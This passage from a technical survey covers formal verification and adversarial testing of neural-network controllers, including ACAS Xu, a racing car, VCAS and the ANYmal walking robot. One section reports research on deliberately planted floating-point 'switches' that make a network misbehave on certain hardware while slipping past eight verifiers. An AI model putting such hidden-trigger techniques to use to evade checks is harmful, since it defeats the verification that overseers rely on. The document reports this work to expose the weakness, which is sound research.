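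In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed that loop. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, just outside the system's range. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions cannot be assumed safe in real encounters, where conditions are worse.

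Some encounters last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second. Bounds loosen with every step, so Bak and Tran avoided using them. They modified the system to round the state to a grid before passing it to a network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs.

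They then worked backwards from the collisions. On the coarsest grid, with spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, 1,267,200 pieces cover every possible collision. If the last advisory before a collision in one of these pieces was a strong left turn, the aircraft's motion during the final second follows a linear formula, which the program can run in reverse to get exactly the states from one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the grid cells that overlap those states, trying all five possibilities for the advisory before the left turn. Wherever the output is not a strong left turn, that history could not have happened, and the program discards it.

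The program repeats this step with whatever is left. If nothing is left, no encounter can end in that piece. If the program gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Because this path is from the rounded system, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

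It found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft. The networks command a turn at once, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent this. Another case is more worrying. The aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, but the networks turn it back into that path, causing a collision that wouldn't have happened without the system.

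In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. The jump happens as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the failure.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft, so the researchers tried again with its speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 m/s). They then proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe for all intruder speeds. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original system had collisions again. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, but an aircraft could use that version.

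Simulation alone would have made the system look much safer. Its developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size under their own assumptions. A batch averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking, so most batches of the second kind contained none. In the 150 million same-altitude runs, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second collided, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

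### Proofs without a time limit

An encounter between two aircraft is over in minutes, but a car on cruise control may drive all day, so a proof that covers only the next few seconds is of limited use for the car. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by dividing the proof into two parts. Both rely on a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. First, an expert uses a theorem prover to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe forever. A verifier then shows that the network stays within it.

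The unloaded cart rolling towards a wall shows why this works. Its safe set is every state with a distance above v²/2. Suppose its controller chooses between full braking and coasting every 0.1 seconds. Coasting for 0.1 seconds brings the cart 0.1v metres closer to the wall, so the envelope allows it only if the distance exceeds v²/2 + 0.1v, which is 8.4 m at 4 m/s. The envelope always allows braking. Any permitted action leaves the cart in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies to every later interval.

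To verify a network that drives the cart, it is enough to show that it brakes in every safe state where the distance is v²/2 + 0.1v or less. Although this is an open-loop question about a single run of the network, the proof covers unlimited time. The envelope remains valid after retraining because it does not depend on the weights, so only the second part of the proof has to be redone. But if a heavy load weakens the brakes, the envelope itself is wrong.

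The envelope contains the square of the speed, but standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, the program checks it against the true curve, so the approximation causes neither false alarms nor false proofs.

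They tried it on VCAS, a simplified system related to ACAS Xu whose networks advise climbing or descending. The VCAS networks have 270 ReLU units each and are different from the 45 that Bak and Tran examined. Earlier researchers had already proved a suitable envelope. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe, those used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The proofs took 0.35 and 0.28 hours on a laptop processor.

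The other six networks were unsafe. For each, the program took between 3.66 and 5.45 hours to list every region of states in which the network fails, up to 49,428 regions per network. It found the first counterexample within two minutes to 1.4 hours. In one counterexample, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network changes this to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

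Even the two positive results are incomplete, because Teuber and colleagues left "clear of conflict" advisories out of the analysis. They also found failures in both of the "safe" networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The proof has an unlimited time horizon, but it does not cover every situation.

### Limits in theory

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. To look for a violation, a verifier must determine whether a given relu network has an input for which the inputs and outputs satisfy a given list of linear constraints. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method for solving it is always fast.

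The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Each clause of the puzzle contains three conditions, q₁, q₂ and q₃, of which at least one must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if any of the conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network computes this for every clause and adds up the results. The total can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every relu network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. This is a statement about the worst case, and it gives no run time for any particular network. Trained networks can be far easier, as the ACAS Xu results show.

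Closed loops can be even harder to verify. The reachability problem is whether a system that starts in one set of states can ever get into another. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) points out that this problem is undecidable even for conventional control systems without a neural network, because they can simulate a simple computer with two unlimited counters. Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every system. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that the problem is still undecidable when the physical part of the loop is trivial and the controller is a ReLU network of fixed depth with just three inputs and outputs.

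The undecidability result is about systems in general, running for an unlimited time. If the physical part is trivial and the number of steps is fixed, the loop unrolls into one long relu network, and the question becomes decidable. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. Teuber and colleagues can cover unlimited time because an expert supplies the envelope and its proof, and the remaining check on a relu network is decidable.

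### The arithmetic of the deployed machine

Most proofs about networks treat the numbers in them as exact, but computers round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors inside Reluplex meant its results were not strictly guaranteed. Many later verifiers address this by always rounding their bounds outwards. However, the machine that runs the network also rounds, and may do so differently from the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes this problem, which rounding the bounds outwards does not solve.

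In single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. Szász and colleagues built units that compute sums of this kind and used them as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was right 98.11% of the time with one precision, but only 0.11% of the time with the other, because the switch changed its answers.

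Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added, which depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the machine handles at once. One network failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received them in batches of ten. The verifiers detected that switch, but all eight tested missed the precision switch and the most difficult of the order switches.

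Someone has to plant a switch like this deliberately, and the experiments give no evidence that ordinary training would produce one. In a network without one, rounding matters mainly for inputs very close to the boundary between two advisories. The verification competition has also had to handle such cases. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the constraints exactly when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but that it still depends on the software.

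According to Szász and colleagues, a proof about the deployed network would have to follow the precision, rounding and order of operations of the machine that runs it, which is practical only if these never vary. Bak and Tran's method, which runs the network on every rounded input, avoids this problem if the check uses the same hardware and software as the aircraft.

### Storing the network's mistakes

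Safety Nets also rely on running the network at every point on a grid. Engineers compare its output with the original table and store each point where the two disagree, together with the correct advisory. In flight, the system checks this small table of errors first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination reproduces the original table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, though a more accurate network makes the table of errors smaller.

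In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems for VCAS and for HCAS, a simplified horizontal version of ACAS Xu. They trained the networks to memorise every grid point, since there were no unseen cases to generalise to.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
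| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit into the memory of current flight computers. They produce an advisory in under 0.1 milliseconds, and the aircraft needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the complete comparison meets several requirements of the European aviation regulator, including one for evidence that a network generalises, which is hard to obtain from statistical theory for large networks.

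This approach suits a controller that engineers retrain from time to time. Each retrained network needs a new table of errors, but making one requires no new mathematics. At the measured speed of about 46 microseconds per output, evaluating all 36 million grid points of VCAS would take roughly half an hour, which is too slow for a controller that changed its weights every second.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between them, the system uses the nearest point, while the original design interpolates between several. The test systems are also much smaller than the real one. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, roughly 10,000 times as many as a part of HCAS. Most importantly, the method guarantees only agreement with the table, so if the table's advice causes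 a collision, a Safety Net would cause it too.

A network may also be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the original ACAS Xu tables without errors by turning them into binary decision diagrams. These diagrams apply a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the bits of the input and store identical branches only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. To check a property, a program intersects the diagram with another that describes the violations, and the property holds if the result is empty. The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the costs of the others. ACAS Xu needs those costs to avoid several intruders at once, so for now the method works only for encounters with one.

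## A verified racing car on a real track: proofs and the models they rest on

The ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's distance and direction as ready-made numbers. Most robots have to work from raw sensor readings, so a proof about the control loop also needs a model of the sensor. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural networks that steer a small racing car from laser readings, then tested twelve networks on the car itself. Ten of the twelve had passed verification, and each of those ten crashed at least once in 20 runs.

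### The car and its laser scanner

The F1/10 car is a tenth-scale racing car, and its track was a hallway with right-angle turns. The car's state consists of its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. The team modelled its motion as

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

v′ = 1.633(0.2(u − 4) − v)

θ′ = v tan(δ)/0.45,

where u is the throttle, δ is the steering angle and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. They held the throttle at 16, which gives a top speed of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s. The network controlled only the steering, up to 15 degrees each way, so the tightest turn had a radius of about 1.7 m. The equations leave out sideways slip because most verification tools can't handle the inverse tangent in its formula. At these low speeds, the team found that the omission made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

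The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 1,081 directions. Since the positions of the walls are known, each reading can be calculated with geometry. A ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular gives a reading of d/cos φ, where d is the car's distance from that wall. Rays that hit the wall at a glancing angle are therefore very sensitive to the car's heading. At 1 m from the wall, the reading is 3.86 m at 75 degrees and 4.13 m at 76 degrees, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading causes 27 cm of uncertainty in the reading. For a ray that hits the wall squarely, a one-degree change in heading changes the reading by less than a millimetre.

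Near a corner, a small shift in the car's position can move a ray from one wall to another, which changes the formula for the reading. If the verifier can't determine which wall a ray reaches, it has to follow each possibility as a separate path. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of rays, so the team gave the networks only 21, 41 or 61 rays.

### Carrying the sets round the corner

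The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to reach top speed, take the turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. The safety property is that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall. The network issues a steering command ten times a second, or 70 times per run.

The team's program, Verisig, represents the reachable sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For example, when s is between −0.1 and 0.1, cos s equals 1 − s²/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.0000042. Unlike plain intervals, the polynomials keep the car's starting position as a variable, so they preserve much of the connection between quantities that depend on it.

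Verisig analyzes the network with the same reachability program it uses for the car, which solves differential equations. Each unit in the network computes y = tanh z, a smooth S-shaped function that satisfies the differential equation dy/dz = 1 − y², so Verisig can treat each layer as a short stretch of artificial motion. For each control step, the program computes the possible laser readings from the possible car states, then the possible steering angles, and finally the possible states a tenth of a second later. It repeats this for all 70 commands and checks that no set of possible states comes within 30 cm of a wall.

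To keep the error intervals small, the team cut the starting strip into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each piece separately. Where that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

The team trained the networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and a more stable successor called TD3. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash, minus a penalty for steering hard on the straights. They included the penalty because networks that steer smoothly are easier to verify. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. They trained three 21-ray networks for each combination of algorithm and size, twelve in total.

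Verisig verified ten of the networks, including all six trained with TD3. For one DDPG network of each size, verification had not finished after 10 hours on 0.1 cm pieces. Among the verified networks, the average time per piece ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 hours. One of the larger DDPG networks needed 100 pieces at about 4.7 hours each, or about 465 hours of computation, which the team spread over an 80-core machine.

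Verisig could handle about 40 rays at most. It verified a smaller 41-ray network on 98 of its 100 pieces, and the team stopped the other two after 24 hours. It could not finish the larger 41-ray network or either 61-ray network. In the successful cases, the neural network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the computing time. The rest went to analyzing the car and the laser scanner, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much.

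### Where the verified cars crashed

The team ran each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more times with nothing covered.

| Networks | Verified | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | 2 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
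| TD3, 64 units per layer | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | 3 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In the covered hallway, the verified networks drove safely in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified networks did so in 19 of 20. The model was evidently a good description of that hallway, but the runs provide no evidence that networks that passed verification were safer than those that failed. They therefore don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving there. The count is also lenient, because it includes any run in which the car didn't touch a wall, whereas the proof guaranteed a gap of 30 cm.

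In the uncovered hallway, each verified network drove safely in between zero and nine of its ten runs. The two unverified networks had eight safe runs and none. The size of the pieces was somewhat more informative than whether a network had been verified. Networks that Verisig could verify in 0.5 cm pieces drove safely in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2 cm pieces. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a network that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to its inputs. That is plausible, but six of the seven networks in the 0.5 cm group were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

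Reflections caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a laser ray, the scanner detects no obstacle in that direction, so a wall 1 m away can give the same reading as an open hallway. The sensor model does not account for reflections, though it was fairly accurate for rays that were not reflected. While the car stood still, more than 90% of those readings were within 5 cm of the prediction. But the model has no term for measurement error, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover even these small errors.

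The team tested this explanation in simulation by randomly removing five rays near the turn for four of the verified networks. Two DDPG networks that had driven safely in zero and four of their ten uncovered runs were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, respectively. Two TD3 networks that had each driven safely in nine of ten uncovered runs were safe in 75% and 83% of simulated runs. The simulated faults reproduced the ranking but not the exact rates.

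Once the model allows missing rays, the networks do steer the car into the wall, so the property is false and a faster verifier could not prove it. The networks would have to change, but the team could not train one that handled missing rays. They had varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise during training, as is usual for narrowing the sim-to-real gap, but a ray that jumps from 1 m to 5 m is a far larger error than ordinary noise.

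### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Programs that verify control loops have become much faster on small systems. An annual competition runs them on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for four programs, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problems for the previous year.

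| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Duration of motion | Time to verify in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | 2.2 and 6.9 min (two programs) |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s | 2.3 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s | 33 s and 58 min (two programs) |
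| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s | no program succeeded |

How a network is trained makes a large difference to how easily it can be verified. The two obstacle-avoiding networks have the same size and do the same job, but the designers trained one of them on whole sets of states instead of single points. The program CORA verified that one about 180 times faster than the other. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed grew too large to be useful.

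All these networks receive the state directly, not through a sensor. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, returned to the racing car and replaced the exact sensor model with a statistical one. A neural network and a filter use 21 laser rays to estimate how far the car is from its intended path and heading, and a simple rule then steers fully left or fully right. The proof needs only a bound on the error of this estimate, which conformal prediction supplies. In the simplest form, an analyst records the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and takes the 951st smallest of these values as the bound. The error in a new run stays within this bound with at least 95% probability, provided the run comes from the same source as the others.

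The errors were concentrated near the corner, so a single bound for the whole track would be needlessly loose on the straights. Geng and colleagues divided the track into regions and gave each its own bound. They then computed reachable sets over 5 seconds. With 95% confidence, the car stayed at least 21 cm from the walls. The computation took 211 hours, much of it spent on branching, because the verifier has to follow both possibilities whenever the rule could steer either left or right. Merging similar branches saves time but loosens the result. In one series of tests, allowing 100 branches per step gave a gap of 21 cm in 109 hours, while allowing only 25 gave 9 cm in 49 hours.

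This method can account for reflections, as long as they are as common in the recorded runs as they will be in later runs. A hallway with shinier walls would need new recordings.

Large learned models still cannot be verified with proofs of this kind. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit at a few hundred neurons, whereas planners that generate whole trajectories from images or language often contain millions. Their method leaves the planner unverified and instead verifies a controller of at most 100 neurons that follows the trajectory the planner proposes. Each proof covers the controller, the robot's dynamics and one fixed trajectory. The robot then chooses from a library of trajectories that passed. The proofs still depend on the dynamics model and the assumed limit on disturbances being correct.

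### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The racing car is a small test of a general objection to using formal verification to make AI safe. Critics argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can prove the symbols match the world. No theorem can establish that the bicycle equations describe this car, or that staying 30 cm from the walls is what its owner needs. A parked car would also satisfy that property. Models of people, diseases or societies would be far harder to write than a model of a hallway, and measuring the starting state accurately enough may be even harder.

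Critics also point out that someone has to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defective parts or altered wiring. A robot whose body can change, like the cart with its crates, needs more than one inspection.

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, makes the dependence on a model explicit. It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and includes uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. Anyone who doubts the guarantee can examine the model and the specification.

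Ivanov and colleagues had all three: the equations for the car and scanner, the 30 cm rule, and Verisig, but the cars still crashed. A defender of the proposal could fairly reply that the world model should not have treated every laser reading as exact. If it had allowed for missing rays, the networks would have failed verification, as they should have. This works for reflections because engineers already know about them. The disagreement is over whether designers can list everything relevant in advance. They may come close for a hallway with known walls, but I see no comparable list for a busy street.

 

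Experts can model the same written problem differently and reach opposite conclusions. One competition problem is to determine whether a network brings a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three of the 2026 programs modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies, and verified that the pendulum reaches the range in time. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a network that reacts continuously, and with that model it found a run that misses the target.

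Writing a formal model can also expose such mismatches. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car on a single-lane highway never collides, however long the trip and even if its reaction time and braking force vary. In doing so, they found that the problem's written specification was inconsistent with the simulator supplied for it. They tried to repair the inconsistencies and found numerous counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training environment.

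A narrower answer to the critics is to treat a proof's assumptions as claims that engineers can list, test and monitor. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three that proofs about autonomous machines usually share:

- The system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the positions of obstacles, at least within some margin of error.
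- The designer knows every action that the machine and other agents might take.
- The equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough.

The first assumption failed for the racing car. The test with the stationary car covered ordinary rays, and the runs in the uncovered hallway showed where the assumption failed. Fulton and colleagues recommend checking such assumptions continually during operation. A monitor on the car could compare each reading with those of neighbouring rays and with the known walls, and raise an alarm when several rays suddenly indicate open space.

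The car would then need to respond safely and quickly, because at 2.4 m/s it travels 24 cm between steering commands, most of the 30 cm margin. The original proof assumes a constant throttle, so an emergency manoeuvre that involves braking would need a separate proof.

Fulton and colleagues consider what a system should do when it detects that its model is wrong. Correcting the model by the size of the error seemed to work when errors were small and intermittent, but they regard this as unprincipled. They prefer a system that identifies the cause of its failed prediction, builds a new model and derives new control logic with a new proof. They ran exploratory experiments in the Atari game *Road Runner*, where a program can learn from collisions without damaging anything. A program that learned the effects of its own actions arrived at much better safety constraints than those based on prior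 assumptions.

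## ANYmal: searching for failures in a learned walking controller

The program that verified the racing car could handle about 40 laser readings. A walking robot's controller may take in several hundred numbers at every step, which is well beyond that method, so engineers mostly judge such controllers by trials. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make a walking robot fall. It succeeded every time against one controller that had passed 1,000 random tests without a fall. It also made the robot fall under a controller that had crossed caves, snow and mountain trails without falling.

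### Two walking policies

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg and has three motorised joints in each leg. Shi and colleagues tested two policies on it. The first is a deliberately simple network with two hidden layers. They call it blind because it receives no information about the terrain. It outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and a conventional controller converts the difference between the target and actual angles into motor torques.

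The second is a perceptive policy, which also receives a map of the ground. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*.

| Numbers the policy receives | Blind | Perceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed and turning rate | 3 | 3 |
| Direction of gravity, velocity of the body | 9 | 9 |
| Joint angles, joint speeds, last joint targets | 36 | 36 |
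| Terrain heights around the robot | none | 208 |
| Earlier joint angles, speeds and targets | none | 72 |
| Phase of the leg rhythm | none | 13 |
| Total | 48 | 341 |

The perceptive policy is a recurrent network, which carries some internal values over from one time step to the next. Its outputs adjust a rhythm generator that moves the legs in a repeating pattern. The terrain map is often wrong. A reflective metal floor can look like a trench, and in deep snow the sensors measure the surface while the legs sink below it. Miki and colleagues therefore trained the policy in two stages. A teacher policy first learned to walk in simulation with exact terrain data, and a student policy then learned to imitate it from a noisy map with gaps. When the map is unreliable, the student relies on its joint readings instead.

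The robot never fell during the field deployments. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, close to the 76 that a hiking planner suggests for people, and stopped only for a detached shoe and a battery change. Team CERBERUS used the policy in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots explore underground courses. A single navigation failure could end a robot's mission, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), so the path planner weighted risk five times as heavily as time.

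### Training a policy to cause falls

The attack policy receives the same inputs as the walking policy. At every control step it chooses a disturbance, which can be a push, a change to the commanded speed or an error in the robot's measured orientation. Reinforcement learning trains it with the reward

r = −1 + c₁g + c₂(ωx² + ωy²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/Tⱼ − 1).

The −1 penalizes each step on which the robot is still up, so the attack scores best by ending the run early. The other terms give partial credit for progress towards a fall. The value g rises from −1 when the robot is standing to 1 when it is lying down, ωx and ωy measure how fast the body is rocking, and the sum counts motor torques τⱼ above their limits Tⱼ. Training took 240 rounds with all the terms, 650 without the g and ω terms, and 720 without the torque term.

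Shi and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, the walking policy's own reward with the sign reversed, but the attack policy trained on it never made the robot fall. Most of the walking reward is for things like following the commanded speed, so the attack policy learned to make the robot walk badly.

Without a penalty, training also produces attacks that jump between the largest permitted pushes in opposite directions, whereas real disturbances are usually smoother. The training therefore subtracts a penalty based on the attack network's weights. For each layer, a program adds up the absolute values of the weights feeding each unit and takes the largest total. Multiplying these totals across the layers gives a limit on how much the network's outputs can change when its inputs change. If the totals are 2, 3 and 0.5, their product is 3, so a change of at most 0.01 in every input changes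 each output by at most 0.03. A smaller product forces the disturbance to vary more gradually as the robot moves.

### Falls under small disturbances

In the first experiment, the blind policy walked over flat simulated ground at 0.4 m/s. The attack could push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the robot's weight. Shi and colleagues compared it with four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-force pushes that changed direction every two seconds, and a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attack succeeded every time.

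The comparison favours the attack somewhat, because it could change its push at every control step. But speed explains only part of its advantage. In a separate contest, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to knock the simulated robot over with a joystick. They could push it and overwrite its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots survived for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An attack policy limited to five changes a second, without access to the joint readings, needed 1.38 seconds.

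Much of the advantage comes from timing. Suppose the robot falls only after ten pushes in a row, each in a specific one of four directions. Random pushes would match that sequence about once in a million attempts, whereas a policy that receives the robot's state can learn which push does the most harm at each moment.

Against the perceptive policy, the permitted disturbances were much smaller:

- commanded speeds of up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and turning rates of up to 0.5 radians per second
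- errors of up to 3 degrees in the measured roll, pitch and heading
- forces of up to 15 N on each foot, imitating stumbles and slips

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. Within these limits, attacks that used only commands, only orientation errors or only forces did not make the robot fall, but attacks that combined any two did. A test programme that applied one type of disturbance at a time would therefore have passed this controller.

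The forces can't be reproduced accurately on a real robot, so for the hardware trials Shi and colleagues used an attack that consisted only of commands and orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, both the simulated and the real ANYmal lost their balance on flat ground, although an early stop protected the real one from damage. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, neither fell. In these trials, the simulator correctly predicted the failure and roughly how large the orientation errors had to be to cause it.

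Shi and colleagues consider the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible". The size of real errors supports this view. On flat indoor ground, motion-capture cameras measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees, and the errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But natural errors do not adapt to the robot's movements to cause the most harm. The search showed that a harmful sequence exists within realistic limits, but not how often one would arise by chance. The robot's record outdoors suggests that this is rare.

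The same kind of attack also succeeded in simulation against a conventional controller on another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks. That controller plans steps with an explicit model of the robot's motion. The search didn't alter the 208 terrain heights, so it didn't cover every weakness of the perceptive policy. On simulated stairs, one attack turned the robot towards the edge and then used the drop to make it fall.

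### Retraining and attacking again

Successful attacks can also be used as training data. In the experiment with the blind policy, the first attack could push the robot to only one side. Shi and colleagues retrained the walking policy against this attack, then trained a new attack that could push to both sides. The new attack made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it towards the side the first attack could not.

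The second attack had more freedom than the first, so this result is less surprising than it may sound. In a more informative experiment, the team trained a blind policy with random pushes only from roughly in front or behind, which left it weak against pushes from the side. Here the first attack exploited the weakness on one side. Retraining largely fixed it, but a second attack then found the weakness on the other side. After a second round of retraining, the robot withstood pushes from both sides much better. Each search had converged on a single way to make the robot fall, so fixing that one gave little evidence about whether others remained.

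The perceptive policy resisted attacks better after retraining. The attack policy generated 5% of the simulated robots' disturbances during retraining, and the rest remained random, because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious. New attacks then failed, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the real robot also withstood them while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot kept its balance with the retrained policy but quickly lost it with the original. The retrained policy followed commands about as accurately as before, with average speed errors changing by at most 0.008 m/s. The failed attacks don't prove that no successful one exists, as the experiments with the blind policy showed.

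Training with random disturbances, the usual domain randomisation, helped but did not prevent failures. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 N withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned attack within the same limit still made the robot fall. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports a similar pattern for humanoid robots. Its attack policy disturbs the robot only in vulnerable states, so the walking policy does not become cautious when the robot is already stable. Random disturbances significantly reduced the success of comparison policies but had no effect on policies trained against the attacks.

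### How much a clean record establishes

The bound calculated earlier from the cart's clean runs has a simple general form. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is

p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 300, this gives the cart's bound of 1%. The 1,000 trials of the blind policy support a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million would take about three million trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6. Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show that the drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm.

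At 20 seconds each, three million trials would take one robot almost two years. A simulator running 4,096 robots at once in real time would finish in about four hours, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated robot.

Independent trials are harder to arrange outdoors. Counting ANYmal's 78-minute hike as a single trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate per trial. Splitting it into 234 trials of 20 seconds would lower the bound to 1.3%, but that is too optimistic because all 234 stretches involved the same robot on the same trail in the same weather.

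The bound also covers only the distribution from which the trials came. A controller can have a failure rate below 0.3% under standard random pushes and 100% under the learned attack, because the random tests almost never produce the sequences that the attack uses. More random trials would lower the bound without revealing these failures. Random trials are still useful for estimating how often a robot will fail in ordinary conditions, as long as they resemble those conditions. A search is better for finding sequences that are rare in random tests but that somebody could cause deliberately or that are common at a particular site.

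### Enlarging a statistically checked region

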